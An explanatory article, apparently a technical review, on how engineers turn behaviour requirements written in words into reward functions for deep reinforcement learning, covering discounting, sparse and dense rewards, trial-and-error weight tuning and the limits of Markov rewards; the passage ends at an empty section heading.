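# Turning Behaviour Requirements Written in Words into Reward Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning

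## From a sentence about behaviour to a number at every step

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action in an environment, such as a game or a simulated warehouse, and receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then changes the agent's behaviour to increase the accumulated reward. The engineer doesn't show the agent the right action and supplies only the reward function, the rule that produces the number. The engineer must therefore be able to rate a solution but need not know how to produce one. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counts this among the main attractions of the method, since it leaves room for behaviour better than any human could demonstrate. Supplying only a reward function also means that the engineer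 must express everything they care about through a single number per step.

The engineer usually starts from a sentence, such as "Fetch the parcel, then take it to the door, and never enter the wet area" for a warehouse robot. A learning algorithm cannot use this instruction until someone has decided what number the robot gets for picking up the parcel, reaching the door, entering the wet area, and every other step. Reward design, or reward engineering, is the work of choosing these numbers and revising them when the trained robot does not behave as intended.

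### States, policies and returns

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which describe the situation at one moment (where the robot stands, whether it holds the parcel), and a set of actions (move north, grasp, release). A transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, since the same action can have different results if a wheel slips or the gripper misses. The model also includes a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. It is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything in the past that matters later must be part of the state.

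A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Following a policy from some starting state produces a run of behaviour and with it a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Their discounted sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot receives 1 for picking up the parcel on its third step, 10 for reaching the door on its sixth, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9 the return is 0.81 × 1 + 0.59 × 10, or about 6.7. If the robot reaches the door one step later, the return drops to about 6.1, although the undiscounted total is 11 in both cases. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. Roy gives the rule of thumb that the agent takes into account about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Since both the environment and the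 policy may involve chance, the algorithm tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all the runs the policy might produce.

In a small grid world, a table can hold an estimate of the future return for every state and action. A robot with a camera has far more possible states than any memory could list. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which computes an action or an estimate of the return from the raw input and can handle new images. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, provably finds the best policy when it uses a table and keeps trying every action in every state, but it can become unstable with a neural network, so its deep versions use several techniques to stabilise it. A training run is one complete training of a policy under one fixed reward function, and the resulting policy may fall well short of the best one for that reward.

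### Four descriptions of one task

People speak loosely of "the task" or "the objective" and may mean any of four things.

| | What it is | For the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour requirement | A statement in ordinary language of what the agent must do, must avoid or should prefer | "Fetch the parcel, then take it to the door, and never enter the wet area." |
| Formal specification | A requirement in a language with exact meaning, so that a program can decide whether a run satisfies it | Eventually *holding parcel*; afterwards eventually *at door with parcel*; at every step not *in wet area* |
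| Reward function | The rule that gives the agent a number at each step | 1 for the pick-up, 10 for the delivery, −1 for each step in the wet area |
| Task metric | The measure by which the designer judges the trained agent | The share of 100 test trips that end in a delivery without touching the wet area |

A formal specification applies to a whole run. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that maps each run to 1 or 0. A reward function scores single steps, and a task metric scores a trained policy, normally over many runs.

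Details of an intended behaviour can get lost on the way to a reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated methods for writing rewards, gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward's author receives the instruction "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker." The reward adds up terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The metric is the fraction of attempts with a successful two-second hold, so eight successes in ten attempts score 0.8. The instruction leaves out the two seconds, which are part of both the intention and the metric, so whoever writes the reward from it has to guess how long the arm should hold the cube.

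Reward functions are the hardest of the four to read because they serve two purposes. Jothimurugan and colleagues distinguish task specification, which fixes what the agent should accomplish, from reward shaping, which adds rewards that help it learn, and they criticise reward engineering for mixing the two. A designer may include a term because they value what it measures, or only because training failed without it, and the code may not show which.

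### The reward design problem as a formula

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the separation between reward and metric its mathematical form. They called the metric "fitness", with evolution in mind. In the notation now common the problem reads:

R∗ ∈ arg max E[F(A(R))], over all R in the set of candidate rewards

Here R is a candidate reward function. A is the learning procedure, including the environment. It takes R and returns a trained policy. F is the task metric, which scores that policy. E is the average over randomness, since two training runs with the same reward can produce different policies. "Arg max" gives the candidates with the highest average score, and R∗ is any one of them.

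Rewarding the agent with exactly what the designer measures, R = F, would be right if A always found the best policy and F could be written as a sum of rewards over steps. Singh and colleagues showed that a real learner can do better with a different reward. Their agent lived in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, and many of them led to higher fitness than the best reward based on hunger alone. The best of all gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, 1.0 for being thirsty only and 0.5 for being neither. Every reward that beat the hunger-only ones penalised thirst in a hungry agent. Fitness peaked when being hungry and thirsty earned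 0.04 less than being hungry only, and rewards that favoured quenched thirst too strongly produced agents that were seldom thirsty but not very fit. This was a toy world with a table-based learner, small enough for exhaustive search, but the effect does not depend on the grid.

Because the formula includes A, which reward is best depends on how the agent learns. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines an optimal reward relative to a "learning context", meaning an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Evaluating the formula for even one candidate R requires at least one training run.

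F can also be hard to define or evaluate. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on rewards for agents in a racing game, assumes that the metric is unavailable during the search, because success may be too vague or too complex to put into numbers, or because scoring a policy takes human experts' time. Even for the simpler parcel robot, the designer must decide whether a robot that delivers 99 parcels in 100 and wades through the water once is better than one that delivers 90 and stays dry. The metric in the table above gives the first robot a higher score, 98 or 99 to 90, although the word "never" in the requirement suggests that the second is better.

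### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward differs from its usual value only at rare events such as success, while a dense one gives graded feedback at nearly every step. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density for a finite problem as the share of all possible transitions whose reward exceeds the base value, and calls a reward sparse when that share is far below one but not zero. The definition sets no threshold, so it is useful for comparing problems but not for classifying them as sparse or dense. Many tasks can use either kind of reward. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025), a simulated humanoid learns to stand up. The sparse version gives it a reward of 1 whenever its centre of mass is above 0.5 units. In the dense version, the reward is the height of the centre of mass, so a half-successful attempt earns more than lying still.

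The sparse version of a reward is usually closer to what the designer wants. Booth and colleagues observe that a reward that exactly matches the task metric is often sparse, and that practitioners replace it with a dense one because the sparse one is hard to learn from. An agent that has never succeeded has received the same reward for every action, so it has no basis for preferring one action to another.

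How much a sparse reward hurts training depends on how often the untrained agent succeeds by luck. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video models on puzzles with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. On mazes, a thousand training steps raised the success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, the rate started at 2.4% and finished at 2.5%. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where an agent turns a sample to a target orientation, a sparse reward (100 on arrival, −1 for every step) slowed training, but the agent ended up performing as well as with a dense one. Sparsity alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, as *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* also argues.

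Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, offer a mathematical account of what makes the difference. They distinguish spatial sparsity, where few actions earn a high reward, from temporal sparsity, where the reward arrives only after a long sequence of actions. Their model agent chooses a series of velocities and earns a bonus if it ends up near a target. The bonus follows a bell curve centred on the target, so there is almost no slope for the learner to follow when it is far away. Learning time grows roughly as e^(d²/2)/d² for large d, where d is the initial distance from the target in units of the target's effective width. By their exact formula, for a final error of a tenth of a width, moving the starting point from two widths away to four multiplies the learning time by about 46, and moving it from four to six multiplies it again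 by more than 8,000. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions. The number of time steps hardly matters, because a late reward only adds a phase in which the agent, having learned to reach the target, straightens its path.

The result on late rewards needs some caution because the model assumes very many episodes and a small learning rate, which removes all random variation from the updates. In practice, a policy learner that credits each action with the total reward of a run gets very noisy estimates, and that noise plausibly causes much of the trouble with late rewards. The result on distant targets depends less on this assumption, since noise would hardly help a learner that has no slope to follow.

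A dense reward gives the agent feedback at every step. For the parcel robot, the obvious choice is minus the distance to the door, so that each move towards the door immediately raises the reward. But if the parcel lies at the far end of the hall, the robot loses reward by going to fetch it, and an agent that looks only a little way ahead will wait at the door without it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns more generally that distance terms make learning easier but may create artificial local optima or bias the policy towards inferior strategies. The designer therefore has to weigh how easily the agent can learn from a reward against how accurately that reward captures the task.

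### A first reward for the parcel robot

The reward in the table above gives 1 for picking up the parcel, 10 for reaching the door with it (which ends the trip), and −1 for each step in the wet area. Whether it produces the intended behaviour depends on numbers that are not in the sentence, even though it looks like a fair rendering of that sentence.

Suppose the robot has just picked up the parcel. A dry route reaches the door on the 40th step. A shortcut reaches it on the 20th but crosses the wet area on steps 9, 10 and 11. The returns from the pickup onward are as follows.

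| Discount factor | Penalty per wet step | Return, dry route | Return, short cut | Better route under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 6.76 | 6.89 | Short cut |
| 0.99 | 1 | 6.76 | 5.52 | Dry |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.88 | Short cut |

With γ = 0.99, the penalty has to exceed about 0.55 to keep the robot out of puddles. With γ = 0.95, it has to exceed about 1.28, because heavier discounting makes the early delivery worth relatively more. An engineer who changes the discount factor to make training more stable can therefore change whether the robot avoids puddles, even if the reward stays the same.

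A huge penalty does not solve the problem. Suppose the dry route carries a 1% risk that the robot skids into the water for a single step halfway along, and the penalty is 1,000. The expected loss is then about 8.3, more than the 6.76 that the delivery is worth, so the best policy is to stand still with the parcel for ever. No finite penalty can express "never", and where floors are slippery the designer must decide what risk of getting wet is acceptable.

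The pick-up bonus can also be exploited. If the robot can put the parcel down and pick it up again, it can earn 1 on every second step, for a return of about 50 at γ = 0.99. Fetching and delivering the parcel earns less than 8. Rewarding only the first pick-up fixes this, but the reward then depends on what has happened before. A reward based only on the current state and action cannot express that unless the state records whether the parcel has already been picked up. Jothimurugan and colleagues make the same point with an agent that must visit a place and return to where it started, where the right reward along the way depends on which half of the trip the agent is on. The word "then" in the parcel sentence requires this kind of memory.

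Many engineers and researchers still write rewards by hand and add safeguards, such as shaping terms that provably leave the best policy unchanged. Others write the requirement as a formal specification, often in temporal logic (a formal language with words for order in time, such as "always" and "until"), and have a program compile the reward from it. The result may be a reward machine, which tracks progress through the task and so supplies the missing memory. A newer approach gives the sentence to a language model, which writes reward code and revises it based on how the trained policy behaves. Advocates of these approaches disagree about where the main difficulty lies. It may be in translating the sentence faithfully, whether a human or a machine does it, and tying words like "door" and "wet" to what the robot's sensors register. It may also be in learning from the resulting reward, which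 could take too many training runs even when the translation is correct. All of the approaches depend on how much of the author's meaning the sentence contains.

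## Why finding the right reward weights takes so many training runs

Most hand-written reward functions are weighted sums. The designer writes a term for each thing that matters, such as progress towards the door, contact with water and energy use, multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results. The requirement usually suggests the terms but seldom the weights. The parcel robot's requirement, for example, doesn't specify how bad a wet wheel is compared with a late delivery. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) note in *Constraints as Rewards* that no systematic procedure exists for choosing the weights, so engineers train agents and watch what they do.

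### The design loop

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) breaks the engineer's work into four steps. The engineer decides what behaviour the system should show, writes a reward function whose best policy would behave that way, trains an agent on it, and checks whether the agent behaves as expected. If it doesn't, the engineer changes a weight or a term and trains again.

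The check at the end rarely reveals what went wrong. Suppose the parcel robot stands still in the middle of the hall after a night of training. The engineer would see the same behaviour in any of three cases. The reward may be at fault because it makes standing still the best policy, as it did with the penalty of 1,000. The reward may be fine, but the algorithm may have settled on a poor policy. Or the run may have been unlucky, and the robot would have learned to deliver parcels in a second run with the same reward.

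Reward and algorithm can also be at fault together, because the best reward weights shift with the algorithm's settings. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) showed this shift in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*. One of their tasks was to land a simulated probe quickly. For each pair of one reward weight and one algorithm setting, they tested 100 values of each and trained ten times per combination, a total of 100,000 trainings per pair. The best weight for distance to the landing platform changed strongly with the algorithm settings, the one for velocity changed less, and the one for tilting hardly changed. A distance weight that fails at one learning rate may therefore work at another.

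They then used a search program to tune the reward weights, the algorithm settings, or both. The table gives median scores on the task metric for one of their two learning algorithms.

| Task | Default values | Reward weights tuned | Algorithm settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated humanoid, distance walked | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Robot arm, dirt wiped off a table (maximum 142) | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

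Revising the reward would have done little to improve the arm's poor wiping, because most of the improvement came from changing the algorithm's settings. With the humanoid, it was better to start with the reward. Dierkes and colleagues found no pattern that an engineer could use to know in advance which of the two to work on.

Sometimes the fault lies in the simulator. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) reports more than 70 experiments, run in fourteen waves, on a simulated four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands over rough ground. An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, read the logs, edited the reward and launched the runs, while a human set the broad direction. In the early waves, runs on rough ground kept freezing. The agent softened penalties, changed how the difficulty increased during training and cut the number of simulated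 robots, but the runs still froze. In the sixth wave, it traced the freezing to terrain with boxes and stair-like shapes, which apparently deadlocked the physics engine. Until then, so many runs had stopped early that comparisons between rewards meant little. Some runs froze even on smoother terrain, and the eleventh wave was the first in which every run finished.

The total reward can't be used to compare runs either, because the reward function changes from one run to the next. In the thirteenth wave, a run with heavier weights on following the commands earned a total of 174.1, compared with 153.4 for the best earlier run. But the new policy followed the commands less accurately, with a velocity error of 0.282 instead of 0.263. A larger weight can raise the total even when behaviour gets worse, so the engineer needs a task metric that stays fixed while the weights change.

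### A grid search with up to three requirements

Roy and colleagues measured how quickly the search for weights gets harder as requirements accumulate. Their agent had to reach a goal in a simulated arena. It earned 1 for arriving and small shaping rewards for getting closer. There were three further requirements: to keep a visible marker in view 90% of the time, to stay off lava 99% of the time, and to avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The full reward was:

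R′ = R − w₁ · [marker not in view] − w₂ · [in lava] − w₃ · [out of energy]

R is the reward for reaching the goal. Each bracket equals 1 on steps where its description is true and 0 otherwise. The agent ignores a requirement if its weight is too low and neglects the goal if the weight is too high. Roy and colleagues tried every combination of seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent per combination for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

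| Requirements besides the goal | Training runs | Steps in total | Runs with a compliant policy that also navigated well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | 21 million | Many, at weights between 0.1 and 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 147 million | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 1.03 billion | 0 |

With the marker alone, every weight produced a compliant policy, because looking at something hardly interferes with walking. Lava gets in the way of the goal, and once it was included, most policies either broke a requirement or navigated badly. One of the two successful runs combined weights of 0.1 and 2.0, and the other combined 0.25 and 1.0. Neither 0.1 with 1.0 nor 0.25 with 2.0 succeeded, so an engineer adjusting one weight at a time could not have moved from one good pair to the other without passing through a bad one. Each combination had only one run, so some of this pattern may be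 luck.

A full grid search over k weights, with seven values for each, takes 7ᵏ training runs, so five requirements would take 16,807. An engineer can search less than the full grid. For the table-wiping arm, Dierkes and colleagues tuned seven reward weights and seven algorithm settings on a budget equal to 80 full training runs, which took about 120 hours. A grid over the seven reward weights alone, with seven values each, would have taken 823,543 runs. Their program trained many candidates briefly and continued only with the promising ones. This method works only if a program can compute the task metric and good candidates perform well early in training.

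A better search method does not make good weight settings more common. In Roy and colleagues' grids, good settings made up a large part of the first grid, 4% of the second and none of the 343 in the third. If each of those 343 runs had had an independent 1% chance of success, there would have been only about a 3% chance of all of them failing, so the true share was probably below 1%. The same team later met these three requirements and two more with constrained reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights during training. However, those agents trained for 10 million steps, so some of the 343 runs might also have succeeded with longer training.

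Other tasks work with a much wider range of weights. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) describes a four-legged robot that learned to run from a reward with just two terms, forward distance minus weighted energy use. The researchers didn't tune the weight because a wide range of values worked. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated human arm movements, found that varying the distance weight across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference, as long as the reward had no term for muscular effort. With an effort term, too large a weight made the agent fail at the task. These results are compatible with the grid search, whose marker requirement was also easy to satisfy. The weights become critical when a term conflicts with the task, as lava and effort do, and each additional term of that kind has to be balanced against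 all the others.

For example, in the seventh wave of the quadruped log, Khandelwal and Gupta's agent set the penalties for wrong body height and for tilting to 10 each and strongly penalised contact forces. Every episode ended with the robot's body on the ground. In the eleventh wave, the best setting found up to then again had both penalties at 10, but with a milder contact penalty and heavier weights on following the commands. Ruling out the value 10 after the seventh wave would have excluded this setting.

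### A choice that no penalty can produce

All this searching assumes that a good setting exists. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which none does. An agent must maximise the probability of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state, and it has two actions. The first takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second takes it to the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it enters a bad state and stays there for ever. The first action always enters a bad state, so the second is the right choice for any p below 1.

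Suppose the designer pays 1 for reaching the goal and −r for every step in a bad state. Counting from the first reward after the choice, the expected returns are:

First action: −r + γ

Second action: (1 − p)γ − pr(1 + γ + γ² + …) = (1 − p)γ − pr/(1 − γ)

The agent prefers the second action if its return is higher. Collecting the terms with r on the left gives the condition:

r(1 − p/(1 − γ)) > pγ

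The right-hand side is positive for any positive p. If r is also positive, the left-hand side is positive only when p is less than 1 − γ. With a discount factor of 0.8, the slip probability must be below 0.2.

| Slip probability p | 1 − p/(1 − γ) | Penalty r that gives the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | Above 0.16 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | Above 0.48 |
| 0.19 | 0.05 | Above 3.04 |
| 0.20 | 0 | None |
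| 0.30 | −0.50 | No positive value |

The first action leads to one bad step. The second leads, on average, to p/(1 − γ) bad steps after discounting, which is 0.5 for p = 0.1 and 1.5 for p = 0.3. The penalty multiplies these averages, so at p = 0.3 raising it hurts the second action, which is the right one, more than the first. The inequality holds at p = 0.3 if r is below −0.48, but then the designer rewards the agent for entering bad states, which Littman and colleagues expect to cause other problems.

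An engineer would have a hard time discovering this by trial and error. When the trained agent walks through the bad state, the obvious remedy is a larger penalty, but at p = 0.3 no increase will help. The engineer usually doesn't know p either. A less short-sighted agent makes the problem worse, because at γ = 0.99 the limit on the slip probability is only 1%.

Littman and colleagues admit that the example is perhaps a bit contrived, but they report the same phenomenon in large and natural state spaces. Their argument covers only rewards that penalise all bad states equally. A designer who knew the layout could put a penalty of 10 on the state that the first action passes through and none on the trap, and the agent would then choose correctly. But this reward works only because of the layout of this particular environment, and it leaves the trap unpenalised, contrary to the plain meaning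 of the requirement. A more general fix is to penalise only the first entry into a bad state, which requires a form of memory that rewards compiled from formal specifications can provide.

### Behaviours that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which behaviours a Markov reward can express. Such a reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of runs of behaviour. The rankings may leave some pairs uncompared. For each definition, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward gives the acceptable or higher-ranked behaviour the higher return.

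A designer can easily express a single policy, at least in the states the agent reaches, by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do. Sets of policies are harder to express. Suppose an agent has two states and two actions, and should use each action in exactly one state. Two policies satisfy this requirement. For both to be optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state, but then the two policies that repeat the same action are optimal as well. The requirement "always move in the same direction" fails in a similar way on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Always going left and always going up are both acceptable, but no Markov reward ranks the four policies that always move in one direction above all others. Whether a step left is acceptable depends on what the agent does on other squares, and a reward for a single step cannot depend on that.

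Abel and colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then solves a system of linear equations and inequalities for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and the others worse. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. Such a test would help a designer working by trial and error, but it needs the transition probabilities and the acceptable policies as inputs, and an engineer who already had an acceptable policy for the parcel robot would have little reason to train one.

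How often ordinary requirements are inexpressible remains unclear. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly all conditions some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the policies in a set became less alike. But people don't draw their requirements at random, and a larger state that records more of the past can make an inexpressible task expressible. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse a reward. These results cover only which policies score highest, not how an agent learns them, so a reward that passes their test may still take many runs to train with.

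### Published figures on hours and runs

Few authors report how many versions of a reward they tried or how long it took. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted a weighted sum by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. Ishihara and colleagues suspect that the successes of legged robots also took a good deal of unreported trial and error. Roy points out that many researchers never face the problem because they work on benchmarks that come with a reward.

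*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports one of the few figures on working time, for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Someone with a good understanding of both the task and reinforcement learning needed about two days to design and tune the cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) and the starting states for walking. Recovery from a fall took about a week. Getting the robot to stand up was no harder than the other tasks, and most of the extra time went into making it do so safely. Hard impacts, fast leg swings and collisions with fragile parts are difficult to capture in a cost function, so the team had to revise theirs several times. The person who trained the recovery policy also had no previous experience with real robots.

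These projects used a fast simulator that ran about 900,000 time steps a second on a desktop computer. Commercial games can be far slower. For *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed seventeen people who create game characters and bots. One designer said each iteration took days rather than hours because the training system could run only one experiment at a time, which limited how many ideas they could try. An engineer recalled a first experiment that collected five samples a second and would have needed a couple of weeks to learn anything. Speeding up the games was not an option because computing power was limited and the game physics degraded. At five samples a second, one of Roy and colleagues' 3-million-step runs would take about a week, and running all 343 in sequence would take about six and a half years.

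Ishihara and colleagues report a failure, which is even rarer. They wrote five reward functions to make a robot with six telescopic legs stand up. Some rewarded closeness to the upright pose only at the end of an attempt, others did so at every step, and all penalised falling. None got the robot into the target pose. The researchers concede that another reward function might have worked, and they had little incentive to keep tuning because they were proposing a method that doesn't use reward functions.

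Khandelwal and Gupta's log shows diminishing returns from tuning. The best velocity error was 0.38 in the third wave, 0.29 in the eighth and 0.263 in the twelfth, and the last two waves brought no improvement. The AI agent did most of the work a human would have done, but it still needed more than 70 experiments. The five runs that reproduced the best result agree to three decimal places, which suggests that they shared a random seed. If so, they cannot show whether the final improvement, from 0.266 to 0.263, came from better weights or from luck, though Khandelwal and Gupta count them as strong evidence that the search had converged.

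## How experts design rewards by trial and error

Researchers seldom publish the rewards they tried and dropped, so Booth and colleagues studied the design process directly. They surveyed practitioners, trained agents on thousands of rewards for one small task, and watched 30 people design rewards for the same task.

The survey went to the AI research divisions of two large companies and to two American universities. Only people who had designed a reward in the past year could take part, and 24 did. Trial and error was how 22 of them (92%) had refined their latest reward. Respondents could give several answers about where they had started: 15 chose intuition about how the agent would learn, 15 chose a reward someone else had written, and 10 chose a performance objective for the task. To judge a reward, 18 watched the trained agent, 15 plotted a performance metric and six plotted the return.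 When the agent got stuck at a poor level of performance, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings; some did both. The sample is small, but the driving researchers whom Knox and colleagues questioned also described using trial and error.

### Four numbers for a hungry, thirsty agent

Booth and colleagues adapted Hungry Thirsty, a grid world from Singh, Lewis and Barto, for their experiments. A thirsty agent cannot eat, and the task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. An episode lasts 200 steps. Food and water are in two randomly chosen corners, and walls block some of the moves between them. On each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating prevents hunger for only one step. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

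The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, written here in the order [hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] reproduces the metric exactly. Because the reward does not depend on the agent's position, a designer cannot reward the agent for approaching the food, which leaves less room for shaping than in most real tasks.

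### The same rewards under different settings

Booth and colleagues chose each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and threw out combinations that obviously favoured staying hungry, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten table-based Q-learning agents on each reward, for 2,000 episodes each, and repeated this with three discount factors and two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates). A reward's score was the total number of steps without hunger across all of training, so a reward scored low if agents learned the task slowly, even if their final policy was good.

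They then compared DDQN, A2C and PPO. DDQN is a deep version of Q-learning. A2C and PPO train one network to choose actions and another to estimate returns. Training one deep agent took 3 to 11 minutes, so this comparison covered only 107 rewards, all written by participants in the later study. Each of these rewards led to the right behaviour in at least the easy layouts.

To compare two settings, Booth and colleagues ranked the rewards under each and calculated Kendall's tau. Ties aside, tau is the share of reward pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

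| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
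| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A tau of 0.07 means that roughly 53 or 54 pairs in 100 keep their order when the discount factor changes from 0.99 to 0.8, compared with the 50 expected by chance. The closest agreement was between PPO and A2C, which work in similar ways. They were also the only two algorithms that shared a best reward, which was the metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1].

Some of this disagreement must be noise, because an average over ten runs is a rough measure when the food and water move around. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] first scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Thirty further runs gave averages of about 139,000 and 15,000, a much smaller but still large gap. The published correlations all compare different settings. Correlating two batches of runs under the same settings would show how high tau could get given this noise.

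The retests with 1,000 runs per reward are firmer evidence. The table gives average scores for three rewards at a learning rate of 0.05.

| Reward | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.8 | Discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 13,000 | 94,000 | Not retested |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 99,000 | 82,000 | 10,000 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,000 | 107,000 | 101,000 |

The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] collapses at a discount factor of 0.5 because it makes being hungry but not thirsty slightly worse than being both. Drinking therefore lowers the agent's reward by 0.05 on every step until it eats. If the food is five steps away, the agent loses about 0.1 in total on the walk, while the meals, discounted by half at every step, are worth about 0.02. The agent does best to stay thirsty and never eat. The lower discount factor thus slows learning and also changes which behaviour is optimal,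 as it did with the parcel robot and the puddle.

A few rewards can work across many settings even when the correlation over thousands of rewards is near zero. The reward in the last row of the table ranked first in the original results at a discount factor of 0.99, and in the retests it also beat the supposed winners for 0.8 and 0.5 at those discount factors. It did worse at the higher learning rate, where it scored 54,000 and the best reward scored 77,000. An engineer can look for such rewards by testing each candidate under more than one setting, though this takes more training runs.

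### What it means for a reward to be overfit

In ordinary machine learning, a model is overfit if it does well on the examples it was trained on and badly on new ones. Booth and colleagues carry the idea over to rewards, with learning contexts in place of examples. Let M(r, D) be the average metric score of agents trained with reward r in the learning contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to the contexts D₁ if some other reward r₂ exists for which

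M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where D is a wider range of contexts. In other words, r₁ wins where the engineer tested it and loses elsewhere.

An overfit reward is acceptable to an engineer who wants one working policy from one algorithm. But if the engineer tunes a reward for months with PPO and then moves to DDQN, the tuning may have to start again. With a tau of −0.04, knowing which of two rewards did better under PPO doesn't help predict which will do better under DDQN. Overfitting also distorts research. If a team tunes a benchmark's reward with its own algorithm and then removes a component to see whether it matters, the drop in performance may only show that the reward suited the complete version. Booth and colleagues suggest writing the reward twice, once as a statement of the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm that anyone may change to speed up learning.

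Two later experiments on very different tasks support the same conclusion. *Machine Intelligence on the Edge* (2025) describes agents that locate patterns in heart recordings. The agents are evaluated by F-1 score, which combines missed patterns and false alarms into one number. One reward was the F-1 score, and the other gave 10 points for each correct detection and subtracted 5 for each missed pattern or false alarm. With the PPO algorithm, both rewards led to similar final F-1 scores, though the F-1 reward was slower and less stable. With the SAC algorithm, the F-1 reward led to a score of only about 0.6, more than 0.35 below the score reached with the points reward.

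*Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) compared rewards for agents that improve solutions to problems such as delivery routing. The rewards had no clear ranking across the deep methods, and PPO was less sensitive to the choice of reward than DDQN. The paper attributes this difference to DDQN choosing actions directly from return estimates trained on the reward, whereas PPO uses such estimates only to guide the training of a separate policy. Each of these experiments compared only a few rewards, so they support the claim that reward and algorithm interact, but they don't show how common near-zero correlations are.

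### Thirty experts with an hour each

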